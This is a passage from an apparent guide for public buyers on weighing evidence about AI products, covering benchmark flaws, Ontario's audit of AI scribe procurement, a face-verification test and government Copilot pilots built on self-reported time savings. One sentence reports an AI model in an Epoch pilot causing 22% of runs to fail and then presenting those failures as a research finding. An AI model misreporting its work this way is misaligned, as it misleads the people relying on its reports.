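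To look for such problems, 29 specialists read the papers behind the 445 benchmarks, which had appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. About a third compared the models with people. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most benchmarks readers could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. About half of the papers presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When two specialists read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little, but the shortage of realistic tasks is too large to be explained by their disagreement.

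Benchmark questions can be wrong. Stanford University (2025) described a method for finding faulty questions that starts with those that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then examines these questions, and people check the ones it flags. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had flaws. In one case, correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place among the models compared. In October 2026 Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others.

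Even a sound benchmark can produce different scores for the same model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch compared four widely used programs for running benchmarks. The programs used different prompts and temperature settings, and one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. A buyer comparing scores from two companies' announcements could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

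### Two well-known benchmarks, and a clinic's or council's question

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had improved in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked the model first of 74, with a score of 65 against a median of 40, on an index that combines several benchmarks, including a version of Humanity's Last Exam.

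Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions from many fields, with short answers that are easy to mark. A clinic choosing an AI scribe needs one that can follow a conversation, perhaps with a parent and a child talking at once, and write down what they said without adding anything. A model can answer difficult pharmacology questions correctly and still leave out of its notes that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. A council's chatbot has to give the answer that applies in that town this month. The council's own web pages are the only likely source for that answer, and they may not include it.

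This test also now has two versions, so a buyer shouldn't compare one model's score on the original with another's on the newer set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam among the firm's legacy evaluations, and the firm's current index uses a refined set of questions called HLE-Diamond.

Another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, comes much closer to ordinary work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, such as animation and product design, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. An agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass. The agent has to complete each project alone, but a doctor who reads and corrects every draft could find an AI scribe useful even if its model often fails at whole projects. The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious the failures were,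 so an unattractive animation and a medical note with a missing allergy would each count as one failure.

Another difficulty is that the clinic is buying a product rather than the bare model. The product may combine a language model with separate speech recognition, the vendor's own instructions and a link to patient records, and the vendor may have picked a cheaper model or setting. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the firm's index. The first words of an answer took nearly four minutes to arrive. Few councils would make residents wait that long for a recycling collection date, so their chatbot would have to run on faster settings, and the best published score might not apply to it.

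Newer benchmarks of valuable work won't necessarily fill this gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks built with 14 specialist data suppliers. It covers chip design, finance, law and eight other fields, but deliberately leaves out government. The benchmark is meant to track the most advanced models where they are worth the most money, which is reasonable for investors and developers but of little help to a city.

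Results can look different when an organization tests AI models on its own work, as Epoch did. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on 11 tasks from the organization's regular work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Six models each got about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

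Hong and colleagues call 65% "still a failed task" because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. An automatic check for a finished report would have missed this mistake, but a colleague who understood the experiment could spot it.

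In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran a follow-up with those two models and four others and found that none met the employee standard, although two of them held the top places on Epoch's own index of general capability. Eleven research tasks at one organization can't establish how the same models would do in a clinic or a council, where some of the work is simpler. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the original test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

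## One purchase examined in full: Ontario's AI scribes

In 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors. It had tested all of them on the same two recorded consultations, and every one had made mistakes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made this public. The auditor, Shelley Spence, could examine the bids, scores and evaluators' comments, so the audit shows one purchase in much more detail than a survey or a vendor's fact sheet can.

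### How vendors got onto the list

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the process in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, an organization that helps doctors adopt digital tools. The agency used the process to draw up a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and others could buy scribes at a discount. They could also buy from vendors not on the list.

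The process had two stages. In the first, vendors signed statements that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. This self-attestation was enough to advance to the second stage, in which evaluators scored each bid on 51 requirements worth 530 points in total. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to win approval.

One of the 51 requirements was a test of the product itself. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a health professional talking with a patient. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems, without the evaluators watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

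This was a better start than many buyers make. The buyer chose the test cases and used the same ones for every product, and people who write clinical notes for a living marked the results. A buyer who relies on fact sheets and sales demonstrations has none of these checks.

### What earned points

When the list came out, OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, said that primary care doctors had helped develop every criterion, including "documentation accuracy". Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) included the statement and a summary of the criteria, but not their weights, which are in the audit.

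| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls, risk assessments and outside audit reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the province's standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
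| Business, such as pricing, training and ease of use | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor's presence in Ontario, including its ownership, head office, local partnerships and experience in the province, counted almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes. Agreeing to sign the standard contract without changes counted more than twice as much as accuracy.

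No criterion in this stage had a pass mark of its own. A bidder that scored zero for security, accuracy and bias would lose 123 points and could still reach 407, which is 36 more than it needed. (The audit's own scoring table lists bias controls and the security documents as indented rows under broader headings, as if they were already part of those headings' points. The maximum scores add up to 530 only if they are separate, and the appendix confirms this by giving security a total of 93.)

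That bidder is hypothetical, and the approved vendors scored much higher than zero on security. But the average approved vendor scored 405, so it would still have passed with 387 if it had lost every point it earned for accuracy and bias.

Presence in Ontario was worth 30% of the points and the pass mark was 70%, so a vendor with no ties to the province needed full marks on everything else. OntarioMD told doctors in its *June 2025 eTips Newsletter* (2025) that vendor location "was not a requirement". This was formally correct, and a foreign company could earn some of the 159 points through local partners. But even a very accurate scribe had little chance of getting onto the list if its maker was new to Ontario.

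### What the evaluators found in the notes

Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine hallucinated details that nobody in the recording had mentioned, including referrals for therapy, orders for blood tests, and statements that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety. Seventeen products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

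Summaries of the audit often give only the lower of those last two figures. For example, C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) puts incomplete documentation at 30%, or six of 20. The eleven products that account for the difference between 17 and six captured the mental-health details in one conversation and missed them in the other, so an evaluator with a single recording could have reached either verdict on them, depending on which recording it used.

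The Auditor General compiled these counts from comments that evaluators wrote while scoring bids, so they leave out any error that an evaluator did not think worth a comment. The counts also don't reflect how serious each error was or how many errors each note contained. The audit gives no results for the bidders that Supply Ontario turned down, so readers can't tell whether the approved products were more accurate than the rejected ones.

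The evaluators found the problems before the province approved anything. Their findings changed little because the scoring rules gave those findings only 20 of 530 points and didn't let the evaluators reject a product.

### How much two recordings can prove

A scribe that makes a significant mistake in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of producing two clean notes in a row. One that errs in 10% of its notes has an 81% chance. A buyer who sees two clean notes therefore has little idea which of these products it is testing. The 3/n rule doesn't work with so few cases, but solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 78% on the product's true error rate.

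A vendor that can try several times has much better odds. If it runs both recordings three times and submits the best pair of notes, the chance that both are clean is 87% (1 − 0.51³) for the product that errs in 30% of its notes. If it can pick the best of three notes for each recording separately, the chance rises to about 95%. Both figures assume independent attempts and would be lower for a product that mishears the same drug name every time.

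The auditor raised this risk because no evaluator watched the vendors produce their notes, but she did not report that any vendor had taken advantage of this. The results suggest that few vendors tried very hard to do so, since 12 of them submitted notes with a wrong drug, an error that anyone comparing the notes with the recordings would have noticed.

She recommended that vendors demonstrate their products live in future. That would prevent editing and repeated attempts, but a product that makes errors on 30% of recordings would still pass a live test on two recordings about half the time. With 20 recordings, its chance of passing without an error would be less than one in 1,000.

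The test is better evidence about the group than about any single product. If each of the 20 scribes made errors in 30% of its notes, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would err at least once in two notes would be about one in 700,000. But the errors were not independent, because every scribe was given the same two conversations, and one indistinct drug name could have caused most of them to err. It seems safe to conclude that scribes of that generation often made mistakes on conversations like these. How often they would do so in ordinary consultations is still unknown.

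### Documents that evaluators did not see or did not check

The province also asked bidders for security documents, or a date by which they would supply them. As outside evidence, it accepted a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes how well a company's data controls work, or a certificate under the ISO 27001 or HITRUST security standard. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary paperwork, but 11 sent none of this evidence, and five did not send the required assessments of security threats and privacy risks.

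When the evaluators did receive a SOC 2 report, they checked whether it was on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of an AI product. They also took the vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

Supply Ontario similarly asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias, such as more frequent errors with some accents, but did not ask for test results. The average score of six out of ten was therefore based on the vendors' descriptions.

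The official pages gave clinicians a different impression. *Tender-20123*, Supply Ontario's page for the approved list, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". In February 2026, three months before the audit came out, Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) promised clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool".

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes and research health technology, think the reliance on vendors' own statements matters more than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they call independent verification the auditor's most important recommendation. A good argument for their view is that a doctor can catch a wrong drug by reading a note carefully, but can't learn from the note where the recording is stored or who can open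 it.

Some of the missing checks needed no technical skill. In June 2026, Giancola and Vescera reported in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* that the site of one approved product, ADGScribe, carried testimonials from two doctors who do not appear to exist. The reporters searched the registers of doctors in every province and found neither name. They also found the same headshots on other websites under different names. The company did not respond to their questions.

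### The government's and doctors' replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors occurred in testing, not in real use. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reports that he also said scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. A health ministry spokesperson told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 doctors in the province were using a scribe program and that there were no known reports of harm to patients.

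Doctors do catch errors. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) interviewed Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician whose scribe wrote that a patient abstained from alcohol, when the patient actually had two drinks a week. Haque corrected the note immediately. Other doctors repeat key details aloud or spell out medicine names to help the scribe get them right.

None of these replies includes a measurement of how often doctors catch the errors. Omissions were the most common failure in Ontario's test. They are probably harder to catch than wrong drugs, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. The absence of reported harm is weak evidence too, since a doctor who overlooks an error has nothing to report. OntarioMD issued guidance telling doctors to review the notes, but the approved products did not have to make doctors confirm that they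 had.

The other common objection is that the test is out of date. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) it was "not news" that "2024-era scribes hallucinated". Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency doctor who helped develop a scribe, made the same point to Glauser and said models had since become far more accurate.

They are very likely right about the models, and the 12 in 20 is not a reliable error rate for scribes on sale in late 2026. But the arrangement lasts until April 2028, with an option for another year, so the age of the test is also a reason to repeat it. The province had an obvious opportunity to do so in January 2026, when it reopened the list. But Supply Ontario (2026) invited only new vendors to apply, so the original 20 did not have to compete again.

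Falk also argued that without a formal program, doctors would go back to using consumer tools that nobody oversees. The audit describes an example of this risk from September 2024, before the list existed, when an unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The province could address this risk and still test the products on its list properly, and the auditor did not recommend that doctors stop using scribes.

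### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

The auditor addressed five recommendations on scribes and other AI purchases to Supply Ontario. It rejected only one element of them.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Disagrees, and considers the combined weight of the mandatory and scored criteria appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agrees, so as to emphasize security and privacy controls |
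| Make users confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Agrees to explore with vendors whether this is feasible |
| Obtain outside security reports from scribe vendors every year | Agrees, and has put annual SOC 2 Type 2 reports into all current scribe contracts |
| Require the results of bias tests, or run such tests | Agrees to require results from vendors |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees to consider them |

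Supply Ontario defends the weights by arguing that the mandatory first stage also counts. A mandatory requirement can be stricter than any number of points, but only if somebody checks that the vendor meets it, and in this purchase vendors only had to declare that they did.

Setting minimum scores would change more than adjusting the weights. If accuracy had been worth 20% of the points instead of 4%, a bidder could still have scored zero for it and passed with 80%. A minimum score for accuracy would have ruled out that bidder whatever the weight. Supply Ontario mentioned security and privacy when it promised minimum scores, but not accuracy, so a future scribe could conceivably still win approval with a zero for accuracy.

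Live demonstrations are practical. A later national program offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year license for a scribe from a list of approved vendors. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that its advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, partly so that each province would not have to repeat the work. The auditor also pointed to England, where health bodies are supposed to use only scribes that the medical device regulator has registered.

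Clinicians choosing a scribe still do not have much better information than they did before the audit. Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V2*, dated six weeks after the audit, compares 29 products by ticking their features. All 29 have a tick for accurately transcribing accents, slang and clinical acronyms. The table shows which scribes work offline or in French, but it contains no error rates. The audit does not name the products that made each mistake, so a doctor cannot find out which ones recorded the wrong drug.

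Fourteen of the 29 are also listed as adding notes to the patient's record automatically, "with no action needed". A doctor can still read such a note afterwards, but the minister's reply depends on the doctor reading it before anyone acts on it.

### A face-verification service tested on 214 people

The same audit also covers the Document Verification Service, which Ontario had bought but not yet launched. It will let residents prove their identity online before they use government services, possibly including social assistance. A resident takes a live video while smiling or moving their face, and the software checks that they are a real person and that their face matches.

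Here the province relied on the vendor's tests. The first, from November 2022, used 214 people. The testers called this group "too small" in their report, and it was not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second test, from February 2023, examined whether the software could detect someone trying to fool it, and included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Ontario's own AI rules require testing on representative data, but the Auditor General found that the ministry in charge had not challenged either report. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

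The audit does not report the error rates from these tests, but even a perfect result would not have ruled out substantial failure rates, especially in small groups. If the software had correctly verified all 214 people, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would be about 1.4%. For a group that made up a tenth of the sample, about 21 people, the limit would be around 14%. The software could turn away one in ten members of that group and still have about an 11% chance of verifying all 21 in the test.

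Evaluators in the scribe purchase found errors that the scoring rules let the province disregard. For this purchase, the vendor's report stated the limits of its evidence, and a buyer needed only to read it and ask for more evidence. The ministry accepted the auditor's recommendation to check vendors' test results against Ontario's population. It says it has since planned a phased launch with more diverse test users, and that people will be able to prove their identity in person instead. The auditor has not yet verified these changes and will follow up in two years.

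## Workplace pilots that rely on what staff report

Ontario's evaluators read the notes that AI scribes wrote, but governments trying out general office assistants have mostly asked staff how much time the product saved them.

The best-known of these pilots tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarizes meetings and searches a user's files. From October to December 2024, 12 UK government organizations gave it to 20,000 staff. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's central technology team, reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

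Two departments in that trial also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that they raised productivity. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Because both departments belonged to the larger trial, the three reports are not independent tests of the product.

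Australia had tried Copilot earlier in 2024. The Australian government's *Evaluation findings* cover the whole public service, and the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers one department. GDS also ran a trial of coding assistants, which write and review program code. Users reported saving 56 minutes a day, according to *AI coding assistant trial* (2025).

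| Pilot | Who got licenses | Measure of time saved | Who answered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government | 20,000 staff in 12 organizations | One survey question near the end | 7,115 users | None |
| DBT | 1,000 staff, about 70% volunteers and 30% chosen at random | One-week diary of tasks, with users' estimates of the time without Copilot | 300 users | Six non-users interviewed; a few timed tasks with and without Copilot |
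| DWP | 3,549 head-office staff, through volunteering and nomination by colleagues | Survey answers about eight routine tasks | 1,716 users | Survey of 2,535 staff without licenses |
| Australian government | About 5,765 licenses across 56 agencies | Users' estimates for particular tasks | 1,556 before use, 831 after | Three questions repeated over time |
| Australian Treasury | 218 staff | None | Users before and after, and their managers | Users' own expectations |
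| UK coding assistants | Software staff in about 50 organizations | Users' estimates for particular tasks | Users at the start, middle and end | None reported |

### From a survey question to 26 minutes

Near the end of the cross-government trial, GDS asked license holders how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answers in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". To calculate the average, GDS used the midpoint of each band and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

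The 60-minute cap was cautious, because it undercounts anyone who saved more than an hour. A bigger problem is that only 36% of license holders answered the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but Microsoft's dashboard showed that about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, so people who weren't using Copilot seem to have been less likely to respond. Even if every active user saved as much time as the active respondents reported, the average across all license holders would be only about 21 minutes.

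GDS also could not determine how staff spent the time they saved. Users said they did more strategic work, but nobody measured whether a department answered more letters or finished its cases sooner.

### Why users' estimates can be wrong

None of the UK Copilot pilots recorded how long tasks took before staff got the product, so users had to estimate savings by imagining how long the same work would have taken without it. In diaries, DBT's users estimated that Copilot saved them 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on each email. DBT then watched five people write a test email. The three with Copilot took 7 minutes 30 seconds on average, and the two without it took 7 minutes 43 seconds. Five people are too few to establish the real saving, and the emails in the diaries may have been longer, but the estimated saving is more than the total time people took to write the test email without Copilot. Reported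 and measured time savings have also differed in some randomised trials.

Volunteers are often people who already like the technology. When DWP compared its license holders with other staff, having a license was weakly associated with job grade (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1) and much more strongly with initial interest in Copilot (0.48). License holders also had a reason to give favorable answers. Their licenses were due to end in March 2025, and DWP's survey in the second half of February asked whether they wanted an extension. In response, 77% said they were "extremely interested". DWP acknowledges that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced the time savings they reported.

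Staff at the Australian Treasury expected Copilot to help with more of their work than it did, and some gave up on it. Most used it no more than two or three times a week.

Managers can't easily correct their staff's estimates. In the Australian government's trial, about 65% of managers saw higher productivity in their teams, but 61% could not confidently identify work that Copilot had helped to produce. According to the trial's method appendix, the sample was large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for the possibility that the 831 people who answered the final survey liked Copilot more than those who didn't answer it.

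### Time saved on work nobody would have done

Suppose an official uses Copilot to make an illustration in half an hour and estimates that drawing it by hand would have taken two hours. A survey would record a saving of 1.5 hours. But if the official would not have made the illustration without Copilot, the department has used an extra half hour of staff time.

Of these pilots, only DBT's diary study adjusted its figures for this. For one week in November 2024, users recorded each task, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task anyway. If either answer was no, DBT counted the time spent as a loss.

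| Task | Reported hours saved per task | Hours saved after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment removed more than two thirds of the saving on data analysis and turned the large saving on images into a loss. The adjustment may be too severe, since an extra task can be worth doing. For example, a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up could help a colleague who missed it. But a pilot that only adds up reported savings counts even useless extra tasks as gains.

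DBT's timed tasks had mixed results. People with Copilot summarized reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for people without it, and their summaries were more accurate. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although the diaries had shown a time saving. Each of these averages comes from only two or three people.

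Usage data provide another check. DBT's license holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would mean saving about 23 minutes per action, which is plausible for a long report but much less so for an email. DBT cautions against comparing its findings with those of other departments because their methods differed.

Press coverage such as Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) led with the lack of any productivity improvement, but the evidence for this is weak. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of DBT's evaluation, which collected little data on it. Colleagues without licenses had not noticed any improvement, but there were only six of them. DBT did not establish a gain in productivity, though a better study might still find one.

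### What DWP's comparison group adds

DWP surveyed users and a sample of staff without licenses who had a similar mix of grades and business areas. The surveys appear to have asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. DWP then used regression to estimate the difference between the groups while holding other measured characteristics constant.

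Before any adjustment, DWP estimated that Copilot users saved 10 minutes. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job type and health gave estimates of 10 to 12 minutes. The estimate rose to 19 minutes when DWP also adjusted for interest in AI. DWP says the increase is because people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so the raw comparison hides part of the benefit.

That could be right, and DWP chose all the adjustments before collecting the data, so it did not pick 19 because it looked better. But users reported their earlier interest after months with Copilot, and those who liked it may have remembered being keener than they were. Adjusting for an answer that the product has changed can distort the estimate. The estimate also nearly doubled when DWP adjusted for one attitude, so it could change again if DWP could measure others, such as motivation.

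The 19 minutes is also an average per task. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 minutes for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes a day, or more than two and a half hours. When DWP asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them each day, their answers averaged about 37 minutes under GDS's midpoint method. People who think they save 37 minutes are unlikely to be saving 155, so part of the measured gap probably comes from differences between the two groups or in how they answered.

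DWP nevertheless presents 19 minutes as the daily saving, and a buyer who accepts that figure still has to consider the people who didn't answer. DWP sent that survey to all 3,549 license holders and surveyed non-users separately, so the 1,716 respondents were all trial participants. It left three respondents out of the analysis because they said they had no access to Copilot. If the respondents saved 19 minutes a day and the other participants saved nothing, the average is 19 × 1,716 / 3,549, or about 9 minutes. The table shows the average under other assumptions.

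| Average saving among respondents | If the others saved nothing | If the others saved half as much | If the others saved the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, adjusted: 19 minutes | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| DWP, unadjusted: 10 minutes | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| UK cross-government: 26 minutes | 9 | 18 | 26 |

Zero is almost certainly too low, because some people who benefited from Copilot will have been too busy to answer the survey. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, at least for the cross-government trial, because many license holders didn't use the product.

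DBT's pilot shows how non-response can undermine a good design. DBT gave about 30% of its licenses to randomly chosen staff so that the pilot would represent the whole department, but these staff supplied only 18% of the diaries. Roughly one in six of them returned a usable diary, compared with about one in three volunteers. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but that comparison leaves out everyone who did not return a usable diary.

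### How the government and Microsoft described the results

The GDS report advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research on the value of such figures. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) described the trial's methodology as "robust". The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, said the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year.

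That number matches 20,000 people each saving 13 days, if a working year is about 230 days. According to a note to the press release, the government averaged the reported savings "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", but only 7,115 had answered the survey. If only those people saved time, the savings equal a year's work by about 400 people. The press release also quotes a DWP work coach "involved in the trial". This is hard to reconcile with DWP's evaluation, which states that frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, had no access to Copilot during DWP's trial.

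Microsoft described the trial to business customers in its WorkLab newsletter. It said the results were self-reported and called the trial a "user perception study". Its chart shows large differences in reported time savings between jobs, from 11 minutes a day for tax workers to more than 35 for project delivery staff. But the chart attributes the savings to all 20,000 workers, and Microsoft concludes that AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast", although GDS had not calculated a return on investment. Microsoft also leaves out the problems in GDS's report, including users' concerns about incorrect information and Copilot's difficulty with complex data.

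Microsoft republished the government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, almost unchanged on its UK news site. A buyer could therefore find the 26-minute figure on several official-looking pages and think that several studies agree, when all the pages rely on one survey question.

### The coding-assistant trial

GDS made 2,500 licenses available for the coding trial, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025. According to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, staff redeemed 1,273 of them, most for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the rest for Google's Gemini Code Assist.

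The trial surveyed users at the start, middle and end, but did not track individuals between surveys. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) lists other limitations from the official report. Users estimated their time savings separately for different kinds of work, so the estimates may overlap. Someone who saves 20 minutes by having the assistant write and check code could count some of that time under both writing and reviewing. According to the official report, users may also have been too optimistic.

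Users' other answers were less enthusiastic than the headline finding. While 65% said they finished tasks faster, only 39% thought their productivity would fall if they lost the assistant. They used 15% of the generated code without editing it. The government took this as evidence that engineers were checking the code carefully, but it could equally mean that most of the code needed fixing.

### What happened after the pilots

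Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organizations in the cross-government trial kept their licenses and that the UK government later expanded to 31,000 licenses. In April 2025, DWP gave all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version. DBT's participants told interviewers they were disappointed to lose their licenses when the pilot ended. Thomas and Woolgar wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) that the findings would inform internal recommendations and that the department was still assessing value for money and environmental impact.

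The Australian government's evaluation recommended that agencies keep adapting their plans as the products change. The Australian Treasury's evaluators advised starting any future rollout with a small group and giving priority to staff who could show a likely benefit. They also suggested testing the effects experimentally once a product had matured.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of how they would use the coding results. Markson reports that the trial was not meant to influence procurement. But in *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), the Government Digital Service (GDS) said the evidence would be the "backbone" of departments' business cases. GDS then set up the AI Engineering Lab, which offers public bodies training and licenses of up to six months for several coding tools. In *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government*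 (2026), GDS says the lab builds on the trial's "positive results".

### What such pilots are good for

Surveys and diaries cost little compared with a controlled study, and a rough estimate is sometimes enough. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would need to shift only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a license. Even the most pessimistic estimate in the sensitivity table, 5 minutes a day, would come to 25 minutes a week. Prices and salaries differ between the countries, and the Treasury's figure leaves out training and support. Still, the case for buying probably depends less on whether staff save 9 or 26 minutes a day than on whether the saving is real and they use the time well.

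Pilots also help a buyer decide who should get a license. DBT's interviewees found Copilot most useful in jobs with a lot of administration, such as human resources, and least useful in legal and policy work, where exact wording and context matter. One user with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate on every word of a meeting, because they could check what people had said in Copilot's record. Neurodiverse staff were also more satisfied than others. A buyer can use these reports to decide where to look for benefits, but not to establish how large the benefits are.

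Everyday use also exposes faults that are easy to miss in a vendor's demonstration. DWP staff found that Copilot's search sometimes returned irrelevant documents because they shared one word with the request. At the Australian Treasury, Copilot performed worse than AI products staff had used elsewhere, partly because of the department's own security restrictions. Other Australian agencies had trouble using Copilot with JAWS, a program that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. In DBT's pilot, 22% of diary respondents noticed hallucinations. Users can report only the errors they recognize, so this figure is not an error rate.

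DBT could have learned much more at little extra cost, because it had already chosen about 300 license holders at random. Giving the same questionnaire and a few timed tasks to them and to a random sample of the staff it had not chosen would have made the pilot a small randomised trial.

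## Randomised trials of AI products in use

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI scribes, police-report software, breast-screening tools and coding assistants. In two of these trials, many users believed the product had saved them time, but the measurements showed no saving.

### Drawing lots for licenses

Suppose a city buys 200 licenses for an office assistant and 500 employees apply. If managers pick the users, the licenses will tend to go to enthusiasts or people with a lot of paperwork, who would probably have differed from their colleagues even without the product. If the city draws 200 names by lot, the winners and the other 300 applicants will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The 300 form the control group, which shows what would have happened without the product. The result then doesn't depend on adjustments like those the Department for Work and Pensions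 had to make.

The draw costs nothing extra, because the city has to turn 300 people away anyway. Someone puts the applicants in random order in a spreadsheet, gives licenses to the first 200 and keeps the list. Drawing separately within each department prevents one department from getting most of the licenses by luck. Measuring the results takes little work if the city's software already records when staff open and close each case. The city should decide what it will measure before the draw, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

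The city should then compare all the lottery winners with all the losers, including winners who never opened the product. If it drops the non-users, it will compare keen winners with a mix of keen and reluctant losers. The average over all winners is also more useful for budgeting, since the city pays for unused licenses too.

A trial that assigns licenses by lottery among applicants provides little evidence about employees who didn't apply. Those employees may benefit less, so a good result is a reason to give licenses to the remaining applicants before buying them for everyone.

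### AI scribes

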